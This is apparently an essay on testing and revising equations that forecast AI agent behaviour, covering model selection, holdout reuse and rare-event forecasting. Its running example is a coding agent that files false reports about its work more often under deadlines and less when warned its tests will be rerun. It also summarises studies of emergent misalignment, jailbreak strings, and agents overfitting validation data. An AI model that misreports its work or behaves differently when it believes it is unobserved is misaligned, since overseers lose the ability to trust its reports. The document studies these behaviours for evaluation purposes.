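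Some philosophers deny that prediction is better than accommodation. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes argued that proposing a hypothesis before seeing the data adds no support in itself. He thought people who do so usually have some other reason for the hypothesis, and that this reason provides the extra support. Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that accommodation has its own advantage.

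Patrick Maher uses a thought experiment to argue for the value of prediction. An observer watches 99 coin tosses, lists the results and predicts heads for toss 100. A forecaster names the same 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the forecaster about toss 100 but not the observer, though both gave the same sequence. Maher's explanation is that 99 correct forecasts are strong evidence of a reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The observer's prediction then seems as good as the forecaster's, because a visible pattern connects the tosses. Researchers revising a model after it fails in one environment have no such pattern, so they are in the position of Maher's observer.

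Data can support a hypothesis built to fit them. In Colin Howson's example, someone repeatedly draws a ticket from an urn of black and white tickets, puts it back each time, and then estimates the share of black tickets from the draws. The data strongly support the estimate, even though it was based on them, because there is good reason to treat the draws as random. In the same way, the runs in X strongly support a deadline weight close to zero in X.

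John Worrall's account shows the limit of that support. The pattern of light and dark fringes from a sodium lamp lets physicists calculate the wavelength of sodium light, if light is a wave. The fringes therefore support a particular wavelength only if something else supports the wave theory. The results from X support C in the same way. They fix the size of the deadline effect during a rerun if the rerun is what matters, but they give no evidence that it is.

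### Overfitting and the Akaike criterion

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the noise in the data. Successful predictions are reassuring because researchers cannot have overfitted data they never used. Researchers who did use the data can get some of the same reassurance by penalising complexity.

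AIC, the Akaike criterion by which Binz and colleagues scored their revisions, does this for an equation with k adjustable numbers:

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the equation. That version is fitted partly to noise in the data, so log L overstates how well it will predict another dataset from the same source. Akaike showed that, for large datasets, the average overstatement is about k. Subtracting k from log L gives an estimate of predictive accuracy. Multiplying the result by −2 gives the AIC, so lower scores are better.

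The deviance differs from −2 log L only by a constant, so researchers can rank changes to the model by taking the deviance of each revised version and adding 2 for every new parameter.

| Change | Deviance | New numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the equation | 92.7 | 0 | 92.7 |
| Shift | 23.0 | 1 | 25.0 |
| Rescale | 8.2 | 2 | 12.2 |
| Re-estimate all weights | 0.0 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Repair B | 0.7 | 1 | 2.7 |
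| Revision C | 0.7 | 1 | 2.7 |

Correcting for repeated prompts, by dividing each deviance by 2.9, doesn't alter the order. B and C have the best score, and they tie.

The criterion also has a loophole, which the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober described in 1994. A researcher could re-estimate all the weights in X, then write the resulting values into a new equation as constants. The new equation has no adjustable numbers, so its score is 0.0, and it beats every candidate whose fitted weights are counted as adjustable. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* (Fatollahi and Alishahi, 2022) reviews Forster and Sober's solution, which uses the example of a kitchen scale. If someone adds 10 kg to the reading when a coin lands heads and subtracts 10 kg when it lands tails, the result is right on average over many weighings. But anyone who saw the coin land heads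 knows that that reading is too high. Similarly, a researcher who knows that the constants came from the data knows that the score is too good.

Fatollahi and Alishahi think this solution would also count against an equation that deserves its score. If a theory had supplied those constants before the test, the perfect fit would be impressive. They propose instead that AIC is reliable only when researchers have a reason, independent of the current data, to consider each candidate. Researchers violate this condition if they design a candidate to fit the data or consider many candidates for no particular reason. The second is a danger when a language model writes hundreds of revisions.

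B and C each contain a small version of the loophole, because both set the deadline weight in X to exactly zero after the researchers had seen that it was close to zero. The table therefore counts that zero as a new number.

Even when researchers use it properly, AIC does not establish how well a revision will predict behaviour under a changed distribution. Predictive accuracy, as Akaike defined it, is an average over new data from the same source as the old. For X, this means more runs in the same four environments, where B and C will always make the same predictions. AIC's penalty corrects for noise in the estimated numbers, which matters less as runs accumulate, but not for an exception drawn in the wrong place. A million more runs in X would leave that error unchanged. Researchers could in principle treat whole environments as data points, but they have only four, and they would have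 to assume that the next environment comes from the same population.

On the overfitting account, then, B has no flaw. It has one new number, supported by 400 runs with a deadline, and will probably predict the next runs in X very well. But it gives no guidance about any other environment, a flaw that is different from overfitting.

### Questions for a reviewer

No single account covers every case, but together they suggest four things to ask about a proposed revision.

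| Question | Repair B | Revision C |
|---|---|---|
| What new prediction does it make? | None outside X | No deadline effect in any environment with a rerun |
| How many cases does each added number cover? | One environment | One so far, and more if C is right |
| Was the reason available before the failure? | It has no reason | Yes, since oversight was already a candidate factor |
| What would refute it? | A deadline effect in new runs of X | A deadline effect in any environment with a rerun |

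A reviewer who applies any of these questions mechanically can get the wrong answer. For example, new predictions are easy to invent. Researchers could add to B the claim that the agent writes longer reports on Fridays. Even if this were true, it would not support the claim about deadlines. Lange makes a similar point about Lorentz's theory, in which evidence for the contraction hypothesis did not support the rest of the theory, or vice versa. *The magic of ad hoc solutions* also notes that people considered some hypotheses ad hoc despite their independently testable consequences. The new prediction should follow from the same part of the revision that removes the failure.

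A reviewer can detect a common type of ad hoc repair by counting the cases that each added parameter covers. *over and underfitting* (2016) describes a team of business students who had to predict demand for a product. Their equation lost accuracy in the early 1980s, so they added a variable for whether Ronald Reagan was president, which improved the fit to the training data. The variable covered many observations but only one episode, and it could not help forecast demand under later presidents. A reviewer should therefore count separate situations, not the number of runs in each.

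Changing many predictions does not make a revision principled either. The single shift of −0.98 changes the predictions in all four conditions and makes the two correct ones wrong. A principled revision may also explain only one case at first, as Neptune's mass and orbit initially explained the motion of only one planet. The philosopher John Norton argues in *Model Selection* that no universal principle favours simple hypotheses, and that appeals to simplicity stand in for facts about the case at hand. For the coding agent, the relevant fact is whether a rerun tends to change an agent's behaviour across environments.

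A reason for discounting a failed test can be acceptable even if it comes after the failure, as long as people can check it without relying on the result that it explains away. Requiring an earlier reason would have excluded a respectable piece of astronomy. In 1919, expeditions to Brazil and the island of Príncipe tested general relativity by observing starlight passing near the sun during an eclipse. Two sets of results agreed with the theory and another, from Brazil, did not. The astronomers discarded the unfavourable set because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror, a reason that nobody could have given before the eclipse. Deborah Mayo argues that the decision was justified because the evidence had put the claim of damage to a severe test, meaning one that a false claim would probably fail. Robert Hudson replied that there were legitimate grounds to doubt the claim. Both were right to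 focus on whether the mirror was damaged.

A reason that predates the test can still be weak. Theories of goal-directed behaviour led Järviniemi and colleagues to include human oversight among their factors before anyone tested X, but oversight had weak and often unclear effects in their data. That justifies listing C as a candidate but doesn't make it likely. With dozens of factors in the literature, researchers can nearly always find an earlier mention of the one they need, so a list of candidates dated before the test is more convincing than a citation found after it. Honesty about the order of events also matters. *State of the field* discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted results she had already seen, and quotes the view that such a lie is akin to fabricating data.

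Refutability is a weak test, since even B passes it. A strong deadline effect in the next 200 runs of X would refute B. C can stop being refutable if it is worded loosely. If its supporters say that deadlines do not matter "wherever the agent feels watched", they can explain any failure by saying that the agent did not feel watched. They should define a rerun by the text of the instructions and state in advance how many false reports would make them give C up.

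### Narrowing the scope

Researchers who trust neither B nor C could stop making predictions about deadlines in places like X, and state that the deadline weight applies only where nobody will rerun the agent's tests. Under C, they would instead predict a definite 4.7% for places like X. They would not need to abandon the whole equation there, because the baseline and the goal weight worked well in X and could stay in use.

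Narrowing a model's scope is common and respectable. Engineers still use Newtonian mechanics for bridges and cars, although it fails for objects that move close to the speed of light. This is safe because the limit depends on speed, which they can measure beforehand, and because they know roughly how large the error is at any given speed. A behavioural model with accurately stated limits is more useful than one that gives confident forecasts everywhere, particularly if someone will use the forecasts to decide whether to deploy an agent.

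Restricting a model's scope becomes evasion when nobody can tell where the limit lies until the results are in. For example, "the equation holds wherever the agent takes the deadline seriously" is evasive unless researchers can separately measure how seriously the agent takes it. "The equation holds everywhere except in X" avoids this problem because everyone knows which environment X is, but it doesn't help researchers decide whether the next environment resembles X.

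Repeatedly excluding environments where an equation fails also inflates its record. Suppose an equation has a 60% chance of predicting any environment correctly, regardless of the environment's visible features. If researchers test it in ten environments and exclude the four where it fails, it has a perfect record in its remaining scope, but its chance of success in the next environment is still 60%. A reviewer can detect this by asking for tests in new environments on both sides of the proposed limit. If the limit is meaningful, the equation should predict better inside it than outside. If it does equally well on both sides, the limit only described past failures.

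Researchers should also report what share of the intended uses the narrower scope still covers, because an accuracy figure for that scope means little without it. Suppose an equation's deadline weight now applies only to unchecked work. If the developer plans to have colleagues check most of the agent's work, the equation has lost most of its value, even if every remaining prediction is correct. The people who use the forecasts must also observe the limit. Stating it in a footnote does not help if a dashboard still shows 18.2% for every agent with a deadline.

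### The persona selection model

The same questions apply to theories in words, where ad hoc changes are harder to see because no one has to add a number. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes two claims about AI assistants. The first is that a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pre-training, when it learns to predict text. The second is that post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say the general idea is not original to them.

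The theory predicts that further training on a prompt and response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way. This accounts for emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained to write insecure code also expresses a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more malicious in general. When users in the training data ask for insecure code, writing it is evidence only that the character follows instructions, and the broad misalignment does not appear.

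Some behaviour looks unlike any character's. Marks and colleagues discuss assistants that state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, contradict themselves about whether 3 + 5 = 8, or comply with harmful requests after a string of near-gibberish. They generally explain this as the language model "trying" to simulate the Assistant but lacking the ability to do it well. They compare it to an author whose character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature. The sentence would be evidence against reading the text as an attempt to portray the character only if it had some other purpose, such as sending a coded message.

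This explanation could excuse anything, since its defenders can call any odd behaviour a bad performance. It becomes principled if researchers measure the lack of ability separately. If a language model miscounts the letters in a word because it cannot count them, it should make the same mistake when it writes as other characters, including a careful professor. If only the Assistant made the mistake, the explanation would fail. The account of gibberish strings is already more specific. Attackers search for strings that make the response open with agreement, and the language model then continues as an agreeing character would. Preventing the agreeable opening should therefore remove most of the effect.

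Marks and colleagues apply the theory to the typical response in the Assistant's turn of a conversation, and they describe cases in which the Assistant breaks down. For example, some assistants eventually produce text that resembles their pre-training data when asked to repeat a word many times. A revision can legitimately exclude such prompts from the theory's scope, because anyone can recognise them beforehand, but excluding any case where the Assistant "breaks character" would be ad hoc, because the only sign of a break is the behaviour that the theory failed to predict.

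Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the theory is, and they set out a range of views. At one end, the language model has goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant. At the other, it is a neutral simulator, and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters it simulates. They say the evidence they review does little to decide between these views.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task it prefers and one it strongly dislikes. In one example, it wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The language model before post-training typically gave each outcome about 50% of the time. A strict version of the simulator view would not predict this bias, because the text belonged to the user's turn. Supporters of that view can reply that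 the Assistant's traits leak into other text. People who think the language model has its own goals can say that it pursued them. Both explanations fit the result. The leakage account would gain support if the Assistant's harmless habits, such as its manner of speaking, also appeared in the user's turn, where they serve no goal.

Hunter and colleagues provide a sharper challenge, because they found that the side effects of strengthening a trait depended on the training method. The side effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had a rank correlation of only 0.42. Noise from single training runs can't easily explain this, because each method's side effects correlated more strongly across different language models, at 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.63 for reinforcement learning.

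Hunter and colleagues conclude that persona theory is "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive, and that it does not explain the influence of the method. In the theory's favour, the traits formed three clusters that appeared in all three language models and partly resemble human personality. For example, agreeableness and care for the user moved together, while punitiveness moved in the opposite direction. But fine-tuning for cooperation lowered agreeableness and care for the user, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. And Claude Opus 5.5 was not clearly better at forecasting the side effects when instructed to reason from persona theory than when given no theory.

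It would be ad hoc, in Popper's sense, for a defender to reply that each training method selects a different persona, because that reply would fit any other pattern of results equally well. A better reply could use the theory's existing claim that each response used in training is evidence about the Assistant's character. If so, methods that train on different responses should have different side effects. Fine-tuning used demonstrations written mostly by another AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, while reinforcement learning rewarded the language model's own responses. The error would then be in the auxiliary assumption that both methods supply the same evidence about the Assistant.

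That reply implies a new prediction, which researchers could test by saving the highly rewarded responses from a reinforcement-learning run and fine-tuning a fresh copy of the language model on them. If the responses provide the evidence, the side effects should resemble those of reinforcement learning more than those of ordinary fine-tuning. The match may be imperfect because reinforcement learning also discourages poor responses, but if the side effects did not shift in that direction at all, that would count heavily against the reply.

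An experiment by Hunter and colleagues gives it some support in advance. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on responses that three other language models had written without aiming at any trait. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the responses, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini, but the correlation of 0.38 for Nemotron was no better than chance. The source of the responses can evidently matter, but this was an earlier version of the study, and it did not compare training methods.

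Defenders could also narrow the theory's scope. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of post-training could produce goal-directed behaviour that does not come from any persona, and they find it plausible that the theory will become substantially less useful. A limit based on the amount of reinforcement learning would therefore have a reason that predates the failure. But it would not excuse this failure, because the reinforcement-learning runs of Hunter and colleagues lasted at most 15 steps of 80 responses each, which is tiny by the standards of commercial post-training. A limit low enough to exclude these runs would also exclude almost all reinforcement learning, and so most of the assistants that the theory was meant to explain.

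## Testing whether the revised model generalises

Revision C predicts what the agent will do in environments that nobody has built yet, so researchers can test it. They need new runs for the test, because they used the 800 runs in X to find the faulty deadline weight and to devise C. Once a failed test has guided a revision, its results are part of the fitted data, and a good score on them shows only that the revised equation fits that data.

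### How much a reused test flatters a revision

Suppose researchers write 20 revisions, none better than the old equation, and keep whichever scores best on a reused test. If the errors in the 20 scores are independent, the winner will on average look about 1.9 standard errors better than it is. Revisions of the same equation usually share most of their terms, so their errors tend to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.75, the overestimate would be about half as large.

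Reusing a holdout set does far more damage when researchers build each step on the results of the last. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no rule could exceed 50% accuracy on new cases. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, chose the 500 strongest and combined them by majority vote. The resulting rule was over 63% accurate on the holdout cases.

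The standard error of that score is about half a percentage point, so the inflation was roughly 26 standard errors. Each attribute had a slight chance correlation with the holdout labels, and the vote added up 500 of these correlations. Researchers do something similar if they check one factor after another against the results from X and keep every factor that helps.

### Algorithms for reusing a test

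Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets researchers consult the same holdout many times by limiting what they can learn about it from each answer.

1. A researcher submits a revision, and the algorithm calculates its average score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. The algorithm compares the difference between these scores with a threshold, such as 0.04, plus a little random noise.
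3. If the difference is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the training score, which the researcher could have calculated anyway.
4. If the difference is above it, the revision has probably overfitted. The algorithm returns the holdout score with noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

Until its budget runs out, Thresholdout will, with high probability, give every revision a score close to the one that revision would get on unlimited data from the same source. It can score a very large number of revisions if few of them overfit. In the experiment with random labels, it prevented overfitting.

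The formal guarantee requires about 1.1 million independent cases for 20 revisions, an error of at most 10 percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the theorem's constants for direct use, and their own experiment used looser settings. Still, testing each revision on fresh data can require far fewer cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, about 335 new cases per revision, or 6,700 for all 20, are enough for the same accuracy and confidence. Researchers who can easily run the AI system again should normally collect fresh data.

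*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an algorithm of the same name for machine-learning competitions, which reveals even less. The algorithm keeps a record of the best score so far. If a new entry beats the record by more than a set margin, the algorithm publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old record, so the competitor can't tell whether the entry fell just short or did much worse. In a version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the record holder.

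The guarantee covers only the record, which stays close to the true score of the best entry so far. The error bound grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. Reporting exact scores gives much weaker protection. A competitor can submit sets of random answers, keep those that score better than chance and combine them by majority vote. This inflates the score by an amount roughly proportional to the square root of the number of entries.

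*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of separate accounts. A team of people or AI agents who may propose revisions at the same time should therefore keep one shared record.

Both algorithms assume that the test cases are drawn independently from one distribution, and their guarantees apply to further draws from it. A holdout of runs from the four existing environments therefore could not distinguish B from C, which make the same predictions in those environments.

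### What reuse has done in practice

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how much harm reusing a test set does. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had studied intensely for almost ten years, and followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Classifiers' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images.

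The later, more accurate classifiers tended to lose less accuracy than the earlier ones. If reuse had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because their developers had had the most time to adapt to the old tests. On CIFAR-10, an increase from 90% to 95% on the old test corresponded to an increase from about 79% to 88% on the new one. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to slightly harder images, and they could restore the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by choosing only the easiest candidate images. Small, unintended differences between two datasets built by the same procedure had apparently lowered accuracy more than years of reuse had.

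Later studies mostly agree that ordinary reuse of a test set does only mild harm, but they also found conditions in which the harm is greater. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 classifiers on five benchmarks. Tuning on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, usually by little compared with other sources of noise, and rankings barely changed when all the classifiers had this advantage. A comparison is unfair when only one side has it, as when researchers design a revision on X and then use X to score it against an old equation that they never adjusted to X.

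Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied AI agents that develop machine-learning systems by themselves. The agents tried many designs and received a validation score for each, and the researchers found no overfitting on any of eight datasets. A variant of the Ladder that revealed only whether each design beat the best score so far worked about as well as full scores. The researchers then gave the agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

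They also found a way to detect the inflated results. Another agent received the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 128 tokens, then tried to reproduce the result. It failed for every one of the 38 overfitted checkpoints and for only 6 of the other 64. Researchers could try this check on revisions written by a language model, but it would miss some bad ones. Repair B, for example, fits in one short sentence and anyone could reproduce its score, so it would pass even if its exception were in the wrong place.

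This type of overfitting may occur without an instruction to exploit the test. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that programs written by language models in a search loop can overfit the reused test without adversarial prompting.

Reporting several scores weakens the protection further, because a revision has more ways to set a record. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the test size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. When the attacker saw only new records for the overall score, its entry ranked first on the reused test but not on held-out data in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the attacker saw the score on each task for any entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. They leave open how often ordinary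 development has this problem. Researchers who revise a behavioural model can reduce the risk by choosing one main score before the test and treating the others as descriptive.

### Designing the fresh test

Before testing, researchers should freeze the revision, including the wording that counts as a rerun notice, and write down the expected count in every condition and the rule for discarding broken runs. If they change anything after seeing the results, they have to run the next test in different environments.

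They should then use most of their runs to test conditions where the old and revised equations make different predictions. The table compares these predictions in a new environment with a rerun notice. The last column gives the number of independent runs that would, on average, make the results 20 times as likely under C as under the old equation, if C is right.

| Condition | Old equation | C | Runs needed |
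|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.7% | 4.7% | No number is enough |
| Deadline only | 18.2% | 4.7% | About 37 |
| Strong goal only | 11.9% | 11.9% | No number is enough |
| Both | 37.8% | 11.9% | About 18 |

Researchers should still do some runs in the conditions without a deadline, because these test the parts of the equation that are unchanged in C. Prystawski and colleagues included some randomly chosen cases, and researchers should do the same here, drawing them from the intended use.

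The test must hold out whole environments. If researchers pool the runs from all environments and set aside a random fifth, the equation will have been fitted to each environment's baseline using the other four-fifths, and the test will provide little evidence about a new environment. Researchers must also decide in advance how to handle a new environment's baseline. They can test whether C predicts the actual rate of false reports, or they can use some runs from it to set the baseline and test only the effect of the deadline. The second test is easier to pass and supports a weaker claim.

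### Counting environments

A large number of runs can give a false impression of certainty. Suppose researchers run the agent 200 times in each of eight new environments, 1,600 runs in all. Runs in the same environment resemble each other, and the intraclass correlation ρ measures how much. The correction used earlier for repeated prompts also applies here:

equivalent independent runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

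Here m is the number of runs per environment. If ρ is 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, so the 1,600 runs carry about as much information as 146 independent ones.

| Environments | Runs in each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 146 |
| 8 | 400 | 3,200 | 153 |
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | 269 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 821 |

Doubling the runs in the same eight environments adds almost no information, and even an unlimited number would be only as informative as 160 independent runs. Spreading the original 1,600 runs over more environments helps much more.

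Even a correlation of 0.05 means that, for a behaviour with an average rate of 18%, the rates in different environments have a standard deviation of almost 9 percentage points. The real correlation may be much higher. Järviniemi and colleagues found language models that almost always misbehaved in one environment and never did in another. If ρ were 0.5, the 1,600 runs would provide only as much information as about 16 independent runs.

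Researchers can avoid estimating ρ by treating each environment as a single result and counting the environments in which the revised equation scored better than the old one. If the two equations were equally good, the revised one would win in all eight environments about 0.4% of the time and in at least seven about 3.5% of the time. With only four environments, it would win in all four by chance 6% of the time. The calculation assumes that the environments are independent, so eight variations on one office inbox should not count as eight separate environments.

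### Baselines and the noise ceiling

A revised equation should predict better than the old equation, a re-estimated version of the old equation, and the average rate over all earlier environments. Where other AI systems have faced the same situations, it should also predict better than their average rate. The test should include a very simple alternative too, like the two-probability equation that did so well in Itkin's study.

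Even a perfect equation would miss some of the observed rates because of chance. With 200 independent runs at a true rate of 18%, the observed rate typically differs from the true one by 2.7 percentage points. With 20 runs, it typically differs by 8.6 points. The highest R squared that a perfect equation can expect is roughly

ceiling = variance of the true rates / (variance of the true rates + noise variance)

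If the true rates vary between conditions with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the ceiling on R squared is about 0.77 with 200 runs per condition and 0.25 with 20. An R squared of 0.25 would therefore be poor with 200 runs but the best possible with 20. Researchers who don't calculate the ceiling may keep revising an equation that already explains all the variation it can.

They should also check the revision against the old data. C passes automatically, because the original environments had no rerun notice, so its predictions there are unchanged. New runs in the old environments are better for this check than the stored ones, because they also show whether the AI system has changed since.

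### When one measure improves and another worsens

A revision can pass on one score and fail on another. Huang and Lee (2026) found a clear case of this in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*. They gave three language models six facts about each of 340 Americans, such as age and party identification, and had the models predict each person's answers to two survey questions about vaccines. They then revised the prompt by replacing a casual description of the person with a formal survey record and varying where party identification appeared.

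They measured success for individuals with weighted kappa, which compares the squared errors with those expected if the same predictions and answers were paired at random:

kappa = 1 − mean squared error / squared error expected by chance

For the group, they used the Wasserstein distance. This is the average number of answer categories the predictions would have to move for their overall distribution to match the real one, so lower is better.

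One question asked how much confidence people had in federal oversight of vaccine safety, with three possible answers. On average, formal prompts improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's kappa by 0.046 but worsened its Wasserstein distance, which rose by 0.036. With party identification last in the profile, the formal prompt reduced the distance for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. A researcher who tested the new prompt on either of those two models, or who looked only at kappa, would have missed the increase in Claude's distance.

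Kappa can rise even when predictions become less accurate, because it is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the error expected by chance. Suppose the mean squared error rises from 0.60 to 0.62, while more spread-out predictions raise the error expected by chance from 1.00 to 1.10. Kappa then rises from 0.40 to 0.44. Claude's average gain in kappa came with a slight rise in mean squared error. In 8 of the 23 comparisons where kappa went up, the mean squared error did too.

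The study also shows the value of a simple baseline. An ordinary statistical equation using the same six facts had a higher kappa than the language model with the original prompt in four of the six combinations of model and question. Huang and Lee acknowledge that choosing their best prompts on the same 340 people makes those prompts look better against the equation than they should. When they repeated some of the runs one to two months later, the formal prompt's effect on GPT-5.4-mini's kappa for the oversight question had grown from 0.057 to 0.125. They could not tell whether the provider had changed the system or the runs had varied by chance.

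The main score should therefore match the intended use. A company that wants to know how many false reports to expect each month needs accurate overall rates. A reviewer who can check only a tenth of the reports needs a good ranking. If the forecasts serve both purposes, the revision should have to reach a level fixed beforehand on each score.

### The final test in X

Researchers can quickly distinguish B from C by removing the rerun notice from X and changing nothing else. Under B, deadlines don't matter in X, so 200 runs with only a deadline should produce about 9.5 false reports. Under C, the notice cancelled the deadline's effect, so the same runs should produce about 36.5. The researchers record both predictions and then run the agent, which files 33 false reports.

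The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly this result favours C:

33 × ln(0.182 / 0.047) + 167 × ln(0.818 / 0.953) ≈ 19

If the runs are independent, the result is about e^19, or more than 100 million, times as likely under C as under B. With 10 prompts of 20 runs each, the earlier correction divides the exponent by 2.9, to about 6.5, which still makes the result several hundred times as likely under C. The count is only 0.6 standard deviations below C's prediction, so C fits the result well and not just better than B does.

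The researchers also run the condition with neither factor 200 times to check the baseline. They find 10 false reports, close to the 9.5 that both equations predicted, so the baseline has stayed the same. The two counts give a deadline weight of about 1.3, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 2.1, or from 0.1 to 2.6 after the correction for repeated prompts. The old weight of 1.5 is well within both ranges.

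B has failed, but C still needs tests elsewhere because all the evidence about the notice comes from one environment. A third equation, E, fits everything so far equally well:

E: −3.0 + 1.5 D(1 − XK) + 1.0 G

Under E, the notice cancels the deadline's effect only in X. This could be true because the deadline was on Friday in X but an hour away in the original environments. A promised rerun may change the agent's behaviour only when there is time to correct mistakes. The removed sentence may also have had an effect unrelated to the rerun, for example by mentioning a colleague who would read the report.

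The next step is to add the notice to the three original environments. With only a deadline, C predicts 9.5 false reports in 200 runs in each of them, and E predicts 36.5. The researchers can also run a version that mentions a colleague who will read the report but won't rerun the tests. If false reports fall just as much, the expectation of a rerun was not the cause. After that, C should be tested in at least five new environments, each with and without the notice. Five is the smallest number for which seeing fewer false reports with the notice in every environment would be unlikely by chance, at about 3%.

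### Forecasting rare behaviour

These tests cover behaviour that occurs in 5% to 40% of runs. Some behaviour matters even if it happens once in a million requests, and an ordinary test will probably miss it. If an agent never deletes a failing test in 200 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. An equation fitted to common behaviour also predicts rare behaviour poorly, because small errors in its weights can change a very low predicted rate by a large factor.

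In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the requests most likely to produce the behaviour. Each request has an elicitation probability p, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour, which can be tiny but not zero. The method has four steps.

1. Estimate p for each of several hundred requests, either by sampling many responses or by reading the probability of a particular response directly from the language model.
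2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such a score is, such as one request in 100 or one in 500.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in deployment.

A straight line on this scale means −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in requests. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a p of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two-thirds. If the pattern continues, it falls to 6.1 for the worst of 10,000 requests (a probability of about 0.2%) and to 4.1 for the worst of 100,000 (about 1.7%).

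Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using up to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed badly. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. In multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and similar behaviour, the new method's forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

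Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, and their forecasts from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The method extrapolates only to more requests of the same kind. Jones and colleagues assume the test requests and the deployment requests come from the same distribution, and they say they did not study shifts between them. They suggest drawing the test requests from past usage or a small trial release. A forecast from the four coding environments would not cover laboratory reports, however carefully researchers fitted the line. Researchers could also extrapolate from a sample of real conversations, like the one in OpenAI's simulation of deployment, to estimate the frequency of events too rare to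 count directly, as long as users keep making similar requests.

### When to stop

Researchers should decide before the fresh test which results would lead them to accept the revision, limit its scope or abandon it. Otherwise, they can keep testing until a good result appears. Someone who checks for significance at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data has about a 14% chance of a false success, and the chance rises with more batches.

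The decision that the forecasts will inform should determine how accurate they need to be. Suppose a company reads every report from settings where it expects more than 10% to be false. If the equation predicts 4.7%, the company will still make the right choice if the true rate is 7%, but not if it is 15%. The direction of an error can matter as well as its size. Chan notes that underestimating a dangerous capability may do more harm than overestimating it, but that heavier penalties for underestimates would encourage forecasters to exaggerate. He suggests also judging the reasoning behind a prediction, or penalising forecasters who consistently overestimate.

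A revision is reasonable to accept if it meets the required accuracy in most of the new environments, beats the simple baselines and still predicts the old data. Further work is also hard to justify when the score is close to the noise ceiling. The revision should be accepted only for the kinds of shift that were tested. If C passes in eight coding environments with one agent, that gives no reason to trust its predictions about laboratory reports or another company's agent.

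Limiting the scope makes sense if C fails only in environments that researchers can recognise beforehand, such as those with a deadline less than a day away. The new limit is also a revision, so it needs a fresh test. If C gets the rates wrong but correctly predicts in every environment that the notice reduces false reports, researchers can instead keep the full scope and claim only the direction of the effect, not its size.

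An equation is not worth keeping for forecasting if it predicts results in new environments no better than the average result from earlier ones does. Another reason to give up is that each revision fixes the last failure, but the revised equation fails the next fresh test just as badly. Each round uses up environments, so the number researchers can build limits how many rounds they can run. With 24 new environments and eight in each test, they have three attempts.

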